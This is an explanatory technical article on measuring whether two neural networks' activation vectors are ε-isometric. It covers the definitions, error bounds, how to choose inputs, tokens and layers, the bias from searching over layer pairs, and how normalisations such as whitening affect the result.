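# Testing whether two neural networks' activation vectors are ε-isometric

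## What it means for two sets of activation vectors to be ε-isometric

Two sets of activation vectors are ε-isometric if every distance between two vectors in one set differs by at most ε from the corresponding distance in the other. An activation vector is the list of numbers that one layer of a neural network produces for one input. Researchers can use this condition to check whether two networks arrange the same inputs in the same shape, even if the networks differ in size or were trained separately. No single paper introduced the test. Its definition comes from pure mathematics of the 1940s, and the practice of comparing systems through distances draws a good deal on neuroscience.

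### Layers, vectors and pairs

A neural network transforms its input in stages called layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, that each output one number, and the number of neurons is the layer's width. A layer of width 768 therefore turns an input into 768 numbers. Together they form an activation vector, which is a point in 768-dimensional space. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one activation vector per token.

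Suppose two language models process the same 1,000 sentences, and a researcher records the activation vector at the last token of each sentence from one layer of each model. The first model yields x₁ to x₁₀₀₀ and the second yields y₁ to y₁₀₀₀. These activations are paired because xᵢ and yᵢ come from the same sentence. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, arranges each set as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. The usual case in *Optimal Transportation and Alignment Between Gaussian Measures* (2025) is comparing a large language model with several smaller ones distilled from it (trained to imitate it) to find the small model whose internal representations best match the large one's.

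Subtracting yᵢ from xᵢ coordinate by coordinate is not a meaningful way to compare the two sets. If one layer has width 768 and the other 1,024, the subtraction is undefined. Even if the widths are equal, the seventh neuron of one network has no particular relation to the seventh neuron of the other. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with the weights that connect them to adjacent layers, doesn't change what the network computes. Klabunde and colleagues note that researchers typically treat the numbering of neurons as arbitrary for this reason.

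Some models allow much more freedom than renumbering. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, study embedding models, which turn objects such as texts or films into vectors so that similar objects lie close together. The training objectives of these models usually depend only on distances or dot products between vectors. Rotating or reflecting the whole space leaves such an objective unchanged, so training does not favour one orientation over another. Signs are also arbitrary. In an example from Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, a network could encode an object's horizontal position in a scene either from left to right or from right to left.

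Comparing distances instead of vectors avoids these problems. The Euclidean distance ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ between the vectors for sentences i and j is a single number whatever the width of the layer, and it stays the same if we reorder the neurons, rotate or reflect the space, or add a constant vector to every point. A thousand sentences form 499,500 pairs, so each model gives 499,500 distances. Both lists are in the same order, so we can subtract one from the other entry by entry.

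Neuroscientists faced the same difficulty earlier. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) describes the problem of matching the units of a computational model to the channels of a brain recording, such as single cells or the voxels of a scanner image. Dissimilarities between activity patterns can be compared without this matching. *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) explains that they allow direct comparison between individuals, between species, and between brains and models. Researchers still use this approach for language models. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) computes a matrix of pairwise distances between each model's activations over the same set of contexts, then correlates the two matrices.

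A table of distances doesn't show what any single neuron responds to, which matters when the individual axes have meaning. Klabunde and colleagues mention word vectors whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". Rotating such a space destroys the meaning of its axes without changing any distance, so a test on distances is unsuitable there.

### The exact and the approximate condition

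An isometry is a map that leaves every distance between points unchanged. In Euclidean space the isometries of the space onto itself are the rigid maps: rotations, reflections, translations and their combinations. Two sets of paired activations are isometric if ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ = ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ for every pair of inputs. Separately trained networks will practically never meet this condition to the last decimal, so a usable test needs a tolerance. The sets are ε-isometric if

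| ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ − ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ | ≤ ε for all i and j.

*Approximate isometries of Hilbert spaces* (Šemrl, 2025) states the same inequality for maps between Hilbert spaces, which generalise Euclidean space to any number of dimensions, including infinitely many. *Isometries and approximate isometries* (Rassias, 2001) states it for maps between any two metric spaces, which are sets of points with a defined distance between them. For two networks, the map sends xᵢ to yᵢ.

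If the inequality holds for some ε, it also holds for every larger ε, so the smallest ε that works is the most informative. For a finite set, this is the largest discrepancy over all pairs. Bogatyi and Tuzhilin (2026), in *Mazur-Ulam theorem with Gromov-Hausdorff distance*, call this quantity the distortion of the map. It is a worst-case measure, so a single pair among the 499,500 in the example determines it.

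In an invented example, two networks process the same three sentences. The activation vectors in the first network form a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. In the second, the corresponding sides are 3.1, 4 and 4.8. The sides differ by 0.1, 0 and 0.2, so ε is 0.2, the largest difference. The right angle in the first triangle becomes about 84 degrees in the second, and no rotation or reflection can lay one triangle exactly on the other.

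Whether an ε of 0.2 is small depends on the size of the set, because multiplying every vector in both networks by ten raises ε to 2 without changing either shape. The diameter of a set is the largest distance between two of its points. The first triangle has a diameter of 5, and 0.2 is 4% of that. This ratio is the relative ε. Some writers may prefer to divide by the mean distance, which is 4 in the first triangle and gives 5%, so anyone who reports a relative ε has to name the divisor. The choice of set also matters a little, since dividing by the second triangle's diameter of 4.8 gives about 4.2%. In *A survey of nearisometries*, Väisälä (2001) similarly writes the error as a fraction of the diameter when stating a theorem about bounded sets.

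Any two sets of 1,000 activation vectors are ε-isometric for some ε, so the claim is uninformative without a scale for ε. Every distance in either set lies between zero and the larger of the two sets' diameters, so corresponding distances differ by at most that diameter, however the vectors are paired. Any pairing therefore satisfies the definition once ε is that large. For example, a network that maps all 1,000 sentences to the same vector is ε-isometric to any other network when ε equals the diameter of the other network's set.

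A mismatch of units can also hide a perfect match in shape. A triangle with sides 30, 40 and 50 has the same shape as the 3-4-5 triangle, yet the largest discrepancy between corresponding sides is 45. In general, ε can never be smaller than the difference between the two sets' diameters, so the sets need a common scale before ε can measure how much their shapes differ.

### Additive and multiplicative error

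The inequality above is an additive condition, which limits the change in a distance to a fixed amount. A multiplicative condition limits it to a fixed factor instead. For M ≥ 1, a map is M-bi-Lipschitz if it turns every distance d into one between d/M and M × d. Väisälä points out that neither condition implies the other. A map that merges two points 0.1 apart can satisfy the additive condition with ε = 0.1, but it isn't M-bi-Lipschitz for any M, because 0.1/M is always greater than zero. Doubling every distance in an infinite plane satisfies the multiplicative condition with M = 2, but the additive error grows without limit.

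If two finite sets of distinct activation vectors are matched one to one, the additive and multiplicative conditions each hold for some constant. In practice, they differ in the distances at which they are strict. The following calculation compares an additive tolerance of 0.2 with a factor of 1.04, which allow nearly the same change at a distance of 5.

| Distance in the first set | Permitted in the second set with ε = 0.2 | Permitted in the second set with M = 1.04 |
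|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.096 to 0.104 |
| 5 | 4.8 to 5.2 | 4.81 to 5.2 |
| 100 | 99.8 to 100.2 | 96.2 to 104 |

The additive condition allows the same error ε at every distance, so it is lax relative to short distances and strict relative to long ones. Suppose that in the first model a sentence lies 1.0 from one neighbour and 1.3 from another. With ε = 0.2, those distances may become 1.2 and 1.1 in the second model, which reverses their order. The condition guarantees that two distances keep their order only when they differ by more than 2ε. Two models can therefore have similar distances between topics but differ in which of several paraphrases is closest to a given sentence.

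*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* compares distance matrices using rank correlation, which has a different limitation because it depends only on the order of the distances. If every distance in the second set were the square of its counterpart in the first, the correlation would be perfect, but ε could still be large.

On a bounded set, a multiplicative bound on changes in distance implies an additive one. For small positive t, a (1+t)-bi-Lipschitz map sends a distance d to at most (1+t)d and at least d/(1+t), which is never below (1−t)d. The distance therefore changes by at most td, which is at most t times the diameter of the set. Väisälä states this result. In the triangle example, the sides change by a factor of at most 5/4.8, or about 1.042, so t is about 0.042. Multiplying t by the diameter of 5 gives a bound of about 0.21, slightly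 above the true ε of 0.2.

The reverse conversion, from ε-isometric to bi-Lipschitz, needs a lower limit on the distances. If the two closest points in the first set are s apart, and s is larger than ε, then the map is bi-Lipschitz with M = s/(s − ε). For the triangles, where s = 3, that gives 3/2.8, or about 1.07, which is looser than the true value of 1.042. If the set contains near-duplicates, s may be so close to ε that M is too large to be useful, or small enough that the formula gives no bound at all.

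Converting a factor to an amount matters because theoretical results about trained networks tend to be stated as factors. Nelson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training nearly determines the vectors at an intermediate layer of a network. Their main assumption limits the factor by which the part of the network from that layer to the output stretches or shrinks distances. They then multiply by a diameter to obtain a near-isometry.

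### Errors along a chain of networks

Suppose networks A and B are ε₁-isometric on a set of inputs, and B and C are ε₂-isometric on the same set. For a pair of these inputs, let a, b and c be the distances between the two activation vectors in A, B and C respectively. Then |a − c| ≤ |a − b| + |b − c| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂. This holds for every pair, so A and C are (ε₁ + ε₂)-isometric.

The sum is a worst case that real sets can reach. If a distance is 1.0 in A, 1.2 in B and 1.4 in C, then A matches B and B matches C at ε = 0.2, but A and C differ by 0.4. So being ε-isometric at a fixed positive ε is not an equivalence relation, because it is not transitive (A can match B and B can match C without A matching C). Exact isometry, with ε = 0, is transitive.

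*Generalizing Procrustes Analysis for Better Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Kementchedjhieva, Ruder and colleagues, 2018) discusses the same failure of transitivity for word vectors. The paper translates words by aligning the vector spaces of two languages, and compares mapping one space directly onto the other with mapping both onto a third space that is their average. If the two spaces matched exactly up to a linear map, both methods would work equally well. Using the average space raised the share of English–Italian test words translated correctly at the first attempt from 66.2% to 67.6%. The paper tentatively explains this small gain by noting that approximate matches are not transitive, so an intermediate space can be easier to map onto than the final one. Its notion of a match is looser than isometry, since it permits any invertible linear map, but the same reasoning applies to ε-isometry.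 The paper relates the explanation to a paradox from Henri Poincaré, who observed that a weight of 10 grams can feel the same as one of 11, and 11 the same as 12, although 10 and 12 feel different.

A researcher with ten networks therefore cannot safely group them by calling any two "the same" whenever their ε is below a cutoff. In a chain of ten networks where each is within 0.2 of the next, the first and last could differ by 1.8. It is safer to report ε for all 45 pairs. The smallest ε between two networks, on fixed inputs and in fixed units, behaves like a distance because it is zero between a network and itself, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality just derived. If there is only time to compare each network with one reference network, and every ε is at most 0.2, then any two of the ten are within 0.4 of each other.

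### Where the term comes from

In *On approximate isometries* (1945), Hyers and Ulam asked whether a map that nearly preserves distances must lie near one that preserves them exactly. Ulam had posed a similar question in 1940 about functions that nearly preserve addition, which Hyers had solved (Šemrl 1998, *Hyers-Ulam stability of isometries*). In 1945 they proved that any map of a whole Hilbert space onto itself that nearly preserves distances lies within 10ε of one that preserves them exactly. About fifty years later, Matjaž Omladič and Peter Šemrl lowered the bound to 2ε, which is the best possible. Maystre and colleagues apply this work to paired embeddings, but stress that the original theorem does not cover sets such as a thousand activation vectors, which are not a whole space.

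ε-isometry has several names. Väisälä calls it "ε-nearisometry" and lists "approximate isometry" and "ε-isometry" as common alternatives, while Nelson and colleagues prefer "near-isometry". Definitions vary slightly too. In metric geometry, *Quasi-isometric modification of Gromov-Hausdorff distance* (2026) also requires every point of the second set to lie within about ε of the image of some point in the first. Paired activations always meet this requirement, because every yᵢ is the image of its own xᵢ.

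The symbol ε causes more serious confusion because papers use it for different quantities. In the main theorem of Maystre and colleagues, ε bounds the overall difference between two tables of dot products. In Nelson and colleagues' definition of near-identifiability, it is the gap that remains between the vectors of two training runs after a suitable map aligns them. Neither quantity can be substituted for the largest change in a distance.

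### The test in order

1. Choose the inputs, the token position and one layer from each network, and record the paired activations. If nobody knows which vectors belong together, a search for a matching has to come first.
2. Normalise both sets so that they share a scale, and state the method, since each normalisation removes some differences between the networks.
3. Compute the distance between every two vectors in each set, subtract the corresponding distances, and take the largest absolute difference. This is ε.
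4. Divide ε by the diameter or the mean distance, and compare the result with a null baseline, the value that the same measure takes when the two sets have no real relation.
5. Find the Procrustes alignment, the rotation or reflection that brings the paired sets closest in total squared distance, and measure the gap that remains. A small ε guarantees a small gap only under further conditions.
6. Decide what the result supports about shared representations in the chosen layers, on the chosen inputs.

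## Choosing the inputs, token positions and layers

A measured ε applies only to the inputs, token positions and layers used to measure it. For example, "models A and B are ε-isometric" might mean that the distances between activation vectors at layer 16 of A and the corresponding distances at layer 20 of B differ by at most ε, when both are read at the last token of the same 1,000 news sentences.

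### How the sample changes the result

Adding inputs to a sample can raise ε but never lower it, because the sample still contains all the old pairs. The diameter can also grow but not shrink, so relative ε can rise or fall.

In an invented example, a researcher runs two models on 1,000 sentences about cooking. The diameter is 10 and the largest discrepancy is 2, so relative ε is 20%. The researcher then adds sentences about law, football and chemistry. Sentences on different topics are far apart in both models, so the diameter rises to 50, but the largest discrepancy rises only to 4. Relative ε falls to 8%, although the distances between cooking sentences match no better across the two models than before.

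This effect can hide complete disagreement about how sentences are arranged within each topic. Suppose two models put every topic in the same place, but the second model shuffles the sentences at random within each topic. If each topic's cluster has a diameter of 5, no sentence moves by more than 5, so no distance between two sentences changes by more than 10. If the full set of sentences has a diameter of 100, relative ε is at most 10%.

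In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) simulated a small version of this case with 20 points in five classes. The rank correlation between the two tables of distances was 0.93 over all pairs, but −0.16 over nearest neighbours. Pairs of real language models showed a milder form of the same pattern on 10,000 web sentences, with an average correlation of about 0.53 overall and about 0.10 over each sentence's 50 nearest neighbours.

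The effect of narrowing the inputs depends on what they have in common, however, so a researcher can't predict it from the number of topics alone. Wu and Khosla found an average correlation of 0.50 for 50 paraphrases of one sentence, close to the 0.48 for unrelated sentences. The correlation fell to 0.33 for sentences that shared a grammatical form but not a meaning.

The choice of inputs can affect a comparison more than the difference under study. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured how well speech models reproduce the acoustic arrangement of vowels in 15 languages. The trained models scored 0.0545 higher than simple spectral features on a correlation measure. Swapping some vowel categories for others, while keeping the number fixed, changed the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average. Increasing the number of categories from five to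 28 changed it by only 0.005. Sample size matters more for ε, because ε is a maximum and tends to grow with the sample. Values of ε are therefore easiest to compare when they come from samples of the same size.

Some differences between models appear only on particular inputs. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compares the language model Gemma-2-9B with a version further trained to follow instructions. On web text, the two models' activations had similar nearest neighbours at every depth. On prompts that test instruction-following, the later layers differed much more. A test on web text alone would have missed most of what the extra training changed.

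The similarity of two vision models also often changes from one dataset to another, according to *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024), which compared 64 models on 23 image datasets. The pattern of similarities was most stable among models trained on images without labels.

Inputs can also create agreement that has little to do with learning. If two images are nearly identical, almost any network will map them to similar vectors in its first layers. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) shows that even networks with random weights can appear similar for this reason. Klabunde and colleagues describe the same problem for early layers in general.

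A researcher should therefore say where the inputs came from and how they were sampled. If the sample covers several topics, it helps to report ε for each topic as a fraction of that topic's diameter, next to the figure for the whole sample. In the cooking example, a reader would then see both the 8% and the 20%.

### Which token supplies the vector

The test usually needs one vector per text, not one per token. The three common choices are the last token, the mean over all tokens, and a fixed word that occurs in every text.

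Most current language models are causal, meaning each token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text, and *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes it as a kind of summary for this reason. But the model also uses that vector to predict the next token, so it mixes the content of the text with information about what might come next.

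*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses activations to find the step at which an AI agent went wrong. On one benchmark, averaging activations over a step's tokens identified the right step 39% of the time, against 29% for the last token's activations. The paper's explanation is that the last token's activations mostly reflect what comes next, though the accuracy figures alone can't establish that.

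The last token's activation also depends on how the text ends. Wolfram and Schein looked up the ten nearest neighbours of an article about ice climbing in two models, Llama-3.1-8B (at layer 10) and Gemma-2-9B (at layer 20). Seven of the ten were the same in both models. Many of these articles had nothing to do with climbing but ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Cutting every text at a comparable point, such as the end of its first sentence, would remove this kind of match.

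Averaging over tokens discards most information about token order. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) used DeepSeek-V3 to compare averaging with concatenation, which places the vectors of the last few tokens end to end. Averaging weakened the similarity between sentences with the same grammatical pattern and strengthened it between paraphrases. Averaging therefore suits questions about meaning better than questions about syntax.

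The mean has a second problem in causal models, where the first token often has a very large vector that hardly depends on the text. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that plain averaging made almost any two words look identical, with a cosine similarity of about 1.000. The paper's remedy was to leave the first token out of the average.

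The first token can make Euclidean distances between mean activations depend on text length. If it always contributes the same vector v, the mean contains v/10 for a text of 10 tokens and v/20 for a text of 20, so the two means differ by v/20 even before any difference in content. If v has a length of 1,000, that is a distance of 50. Two networks could then appear to agree only because both sets of distances reflect the number of tokens. Dropping the first token solves this problem, and normalisation can handle other very large coordinates.

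Reading the vector at a fixed word, such as "bank", keeps the word constant while its context varies. In a causal model, the word has to come late in the sentence, because its vector can't reflect anything after it. In "The bank raised its rates", the vector at "bank" can't reflect "raised its rates". An ε measured on one word is also weak evidence about other words.

No single way of choosing or combining tokens is best for every purpose. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* tried to detect environmental, social and governance themes in text. Using the last token worked best for the environmental theme, while taking each neuron's largest value over all tokens worked best for the other two. *PoolBench* (2026) compares 19 such rules. Whichever rule a researcher picks, it has to be the same for both networks.

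### When the tokenisers differ

Two models often split the same text into different tokens. *SharedSAE* (2026) gives the example of "1989", which may be one token in one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", in another. If the researcher records one vector per text, the i-th vector in each set still comes from the i-th text, but the last tokens may cover different amounts of text. For a sentence that ends in "1989", the last token is the whole year in the first model and only the final digit in the second.

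If the researcher records a vector for every token, the vectors can't be paired by position alone. After "1989", every position in the second model is one ahead of the first, so the two models' tenth tokens no longer correspond. The solution is to keep only the positions where both tokenisers end a token at the same character. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) does this for pairs of models by comparing token boundaries in the underlying bytes. *SharedSAE* aligned four models at once and kept about 348 positions from passages of roughly 370 tokens, so the loss can be small for models with similar tokenisers. A fixed word that spans several tokens also has to be matched at a shared end point, so its last token is the natural place to read the vector.

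The tokeniser can still affect the vectors after the positions are paired. *TokDrift* (2025) changed the naming style or spacing of code so that a model received different tokens. The similarity between the vectors before and after the change was almost zero in the first layer, and rose with depth for most changes. The early layers of two models can therefore differ just because their tokenisers do.

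### How vectors change with depth

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block takes the vectors from the block below and adds something to them. "Layer 10" usually means the output of the tenth block.

Activations in early layers depend heavily on which words the input contains. Wu and Khosla gave one model intact sentences and another the same sentences with their words in random order. In the first layer, the two models' distances agreed almost as well as when both received intact sentences. In deeper layers, they agreed much less. Paraphrases produced agreement closer to that for intact sentences in those layers.

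Acevedo and colleagues found that in DeepSeek-V3, paraphrases had dissimilar vectors in the early layers and similar ones in the central layers, with a clear drop in similarity only at the last layer. Sentences with the same grammatical pattern had similar vectors at all depths. The central layers are therefore a sensible first choice for a test about meaning, although the exact depth varies. In the smaller model Gemma3-12b, the layers where paraphrases had similar vectors came earlier.

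Training choices can also change the layer at which representations align. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) studied where English and German sentences with the same meaning become similar inside one model. The sentences first reached a high alignment score at layer 13 with a tokeniser built for 419 languages, and at layer 10 with one built for two.

The length of the vectors usually changes as well, because each block adds to a vector instead of replacing it. Suppose a vector starts with length 1 and each block adds a piece of length 1 at right angles to everything before it. Its length is 2 after three blocks and 5 after 24. Real blocks are less regular, but distances often grow along with lengths, so a raw ε from an early layer isn't comparable with one from a late layer. Relative ε corrects for this growth, whereas a search for the smallest raw ε would tend to select early layers just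 because their distances are short.

### Matching the layers

If two networks have the same architecture and number of layers, matching layers by index is reasonable, so layer 10 goes with layer 10. For networks of different depths, a common alternative is to match by relative depth, which pairs layers that are the same fraction of the way through, such as layer 16 of a 32-layer model and layer 40 of an 80-layer model.

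The best evidence for matching layers by relative depth comes from Wolfram and Schein, who compared every layer of 24 language models with every layer of the others. They used 2,048 web texts and counted how many nearest neighbours each pair of layers shared. For every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths shared more neighbours on average than other layers did.

Layers at the same relative depth correspond only approximately. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) with Mistral-7B (32 layers), the early layers corresponded almost one to one, while the larger model's middle layers corresponded to far fewer layers in the smaller model. Matching by relative depth would pair Llama's layer 15 with Mistral's layer 6, whereas a one-to-one match pairs it with Mistral's layer 15.

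Even this rough correspondence depends on the inputs. It disappeared when Wolfram and Schein replaced the web texts with random strings of characters. Early and late layers all resembled one another, largely because they grouped strings by their last few characters, while the middle layers of different models had little in common.

The third option is to compute ε for every pair of layers, one from each network. This requires no assumption about which layers correspond, but reporting only the best result creates a new problem.

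### The error from searching for the best pair

Two 32-layer models have 32 × 32 = 1,024 layer pairs. The smallest ε among them is correct for the sampled inputs, but it tends to be too low as an estimate for new inputs, because the search favours pairs that happened to do well on this sample.

Suppose every layer pair has a typical relative ε of 10%, and the choice of sample shifts each result by a random amount with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the 1,024 shifts were independent and normally distributed, the smallest result would be below 7% on average. The real bias would be smaller because neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so their shifts are not independent.

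Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, analyse the same error for similarity scores, where the search is for the largest value. They built artificial models whose layers were pure noise, and the best score rose with the number of layers even though the models were unrelated. Deeper networks can therefore look more alike because they have more pairs of layers to search. The upper bound on the error grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. Going from 1,024 pairs to 4,096 raises it by only about 10%, so most of the error is already present in models of moderate size.

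The method used to summarise a grid can change the result considerably. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compared 276 pairs of language models on web text. The lowest score of any pair was 0.106 when averaged over the whole grid and 0.288 when averaged over only the best matches. Part of that gap is expected, since there is no reason for the first layer of one model to resemble the last layer of another.

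The simplest remedy is to split the inputs. With 1,000 sentences, a researcher can use 500 to choose the layer pair and report ε on the other 500. Sentences from the same document, and paraphrases of each other, belong in the same half, because otherwise the second half partly repeats the first. The reported ε then covers 124,750 pairwise distances instead of 499,500. A maximum over fewer distances tends to be smaller, so the report should state the number of inputs.

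Gröger and colleagues use a different correction, which *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also adopts. They shuffle the pairing of the inputs, recompute the whole grid and take its best score, repeating this many times to obtain a null baseline for the best score. This tests whether the best pair of layers beats chance but doesn't estimate that pair's ε on new inputs, so a careful study can use both corrections. Fixing the layers before looking at any results avoids the search.

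The whole grid of relative ε is worth publishing in every case, most easily as a heat map. A band of low values from the first layers to the last would suggest that the networks pass through similar stages. A single low value surrounded by high ones is more likely to be luck, since neighbouring layers usually have similar vectors. Readers interested in a different depth can also find the value they need in the grid.

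## Normalising the vectors, and what each normalisation removes

A researcher can compute ε directly from the paired activations or normalise the vectors first. The two sets may differ in average position, overall scale, the lengths of individual vectors, or how far the vectors spread in each direction. Each normalisation removes some of these differences, so the test can no longer detect them.

### One pair of sets, several values of ε

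Suppose network A maps four inputs to the set X = {(1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1)}, and network B maps the same inputs to Y = {(3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1)}. Y is X stretched threefold along the horizontal axis. Each set has six pairwise distances: one between the two horizontal points, one between the two vertical points, and four equal ones between a horizontal and a vertical point. The table gives each distance in X and then in Y.

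| Normalisation | Horizontal pair | Vertical pair | Mixed pairs | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 6 | 2 and 2 | 1.41 and 3.16 | 4 |
| Equal mean distances (Y times 0.468) | 2 and 2.81 | 2 and 0.94 | 1.41 and 1.48 | 1.06 |
| Best single scale factor (Y times 0.5) | 2 and 3 | 2 and 1 | 1.41 and 1.58 | 1 |
| Unit length | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 1.41 and 1.41 | 0 |
| Whitening | 2.83 and 2.83 | 2.83 and 2.83 | 2 and 2 | 0 |

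The diameter of X is 2, so relative ε is 200% in the first row, about 50% in the next two and zero in the last two. The networks are the same in every row, so the choice of normalisation alone can decide whether they pass the test. The zeros are misleading if the horizontal stretch is a real difference between the networks, whereas the ε of 4 in the first row is misleading if the stretch comes only from the choice of units.

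### Centring and overall scale

Centring subtracts the mean of a set of vectors from each vector in the set. This leaves ε unchanged, so centring matters only when a later step, such as scaling to unit length, depends on where the origin is.

For example, suppose a third network adds 10 to the first coordinate of every point in X, which gives (11, 0), (9, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1). The raw ε between this set and X is 0. If we scale every vector to unit length without centring, (11, 0) and (9, 0) both become (1, 0). The distance between them is then 0, while the corresponding distance in X is 2. So ε rises to 2, the largest value that unit vectors allow. Centring both sets before scaling keeps ε at 0.

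Real models have such offsets. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) compared 30 sets of representations from language, image and multimodal models on a dataset of captioned images. Centring the vectors and rescaling them to unit length raised the nearest-neighbour overlap for every pair of models. They interpret the mean as partly reflecting a model's architecture and training instead of the inputs. But higher agreement alone can't prove that a normalisation is right, as the four-point example shows.

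Multiplying every vector in a set by the same number can remove the difference in overall size between the two sets, while preserving the ratio between any two distances within a set. Researchers usually choose the factor that gives both sets the same mean distance or the same diameter. They can also search for the factor that minimises ε, which is a short calculation on the two lists of distances. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) removes the effect of overall scale from a different measure by setting one of that measure's parameters to a fraction of the median distance.

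### Unit length and standardised coordinates

Scaling each vector to unit length discards its length and keeps its direction. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them and cos θ is their cosine similarity, so the test now compares angles. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) found that 28 of the 29 text-embedding models it audited already produced vectors of length 1.

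Scaling to unit length removed the stretch in the four-point example only because every point lay on an axis. Suppose we add (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to X, and their stretched versions (3, 1) and (−3, −1) to Y. The stretch reduces the angle with the horizontal axis from 45 degrees for (1, 1) to about 18 degrees for (3, 1). Scaling to unit length doesn't change these angles, so ε is about 0.45, while whitening still gives an ε of exactly 0.

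Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so every neuron has the same variance. It also gives ε = 0 for the original four points, because the stretch runs along an axis. But if we rotate Y by 45 degrees, both of its coordinates have a variance of 2.5, so standardising divides the whole set by 1.58 and leaves the stretch in place. The standardised X has a diameter of 2.83, and ε is 1.56.

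Rotating Y preserves all its distances, but with standardising, it changes the result from 0 to 1.56. Standardising therefore suits comparisons in which individual neurons have a meaning, but is a poor choice if the orientation of each network's space is arbitrary.

### Why whitening tests linear equivalence

Whitening rescales a set of vectors along its principal axes so that the variance is 1 in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. We whiten because we can often stretch a network's activations without changing its output. If a layer outputs h and the next step multiplies h by a matrix W, then replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ leaves the product Wh unchanged for any invertible matrix D.

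Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, made this replacement in a small network trained on handwritten digits. The network's predictions stayed the same, but about 28% of nearest neighbours changed. In a small image classifier, a stronger distortion changed the nearest neighbour of about 37% of inputs. Cain concludes that researchers should either use measures that ignore such maps or fix the coordinates, for instance by whitening.

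The argument is strongest where the next step is linear. Cain notes that the experiments inserted the distortion at one layer of fairly small models, and that the normalisation layers and residual connections of large transformers may limit how freely the distortion can vary. Also, even if D could be anything, that doesn't mean its value after training is random. If two networks have similar distances without whitening, they have more in common than the argument implies they must.

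To see what whitening does to distances, let Σ be the covariance matrix of the first set, which records the variance of each coordinate and how each pair of coordinates varies together. A whitening matrix V satisfies VΣVᵀ = I, so VᵀV = Σ⁻¹. If d = xᵢ − xⱼ, the squared distance after whitening is

‖Vd‖² = dᵀVᵀVd = dᵀΣ⁻¹d.

Now suppose that an invertible linear map A and a shift b produce the second set, so yᵢ = Axᵢ + b. The shift cancels when we subtract two vectors, so the difference yᵢ − yⱼ is Ad. The covariance matrix of the second set is AΣAᵀ. Its squared distance after whitening is therefore

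(Ad)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Ad) = dᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹Σ⁻¹A⁻¹Ad = dᵀΣ⁻¹d.

This equals the squared distance in the first set for every pair of inputs, so ε is 0 no matter how severely A distorts the original shape.

The converse also holds. If ε is 0 after whitening, a rigid map takes one whitened set onto the other. Undoing both whitenings turns this rigid map into an invertible linear map, plus a shift, between the original sets. A test on whitened vectors therefore tests for linear equivalence, which is a weaker relation than isometry.

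The choice of whitening algorithm doesn't affect ε, because the results differ only by a rotation or reflection, which preserves distances. *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance* (2024) points out that any rotation of whitened data is also whitened. *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (2026) proves that every whitening matrix is Σ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, up to a rotation or reflection.

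### When whitening misleads

Whitening needs many more inputs than the layer has neurons. With n inputs and a layer of at least n − 1 neurons, the centred vectors typically vary in n − 1 directions. Whitening them within those directions places every pair of vectors √(2n) apart, if the covariance is an average over the n inputs. For 1,000 sentences, all pairwise distances in both networks become about 44.7, so ε is 0 even if the networks have nothing in common.

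A layer of width 4,096 would pass this test automatically. *Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data* (2023) notes, citing earlier work, that any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same score to all layers wider than the number of inputs. A width of 768 avoids this extreme case, but the problem remains because, by the same algebra, no whitened distance can exceed 44.7, and the root-mean-square distance is already 39.2.

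Whitening also amplifies noise, because it divides each direction by its standard deviation. In Cain's digits network, the variances ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6. An error of 0.1 in the direction with the least variance becomes 0.1/√0.015, or about 0.82, while the same error in the direction with the most variance becomes about 0.017. Since ε is a maximum, a small random difference in a nearly constant direction can determine it.

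Nelson and colleagues find the same dependence in theory. They consider representations from two training runs that match up to a linear map and an error ε. To these they apply whitening, followed by independent component analysis, a method for finding statistically independent directions. They prove that the remaining error is at most Kε + K′ε², where the constants K and K′ depend partly on the variances in different directions.

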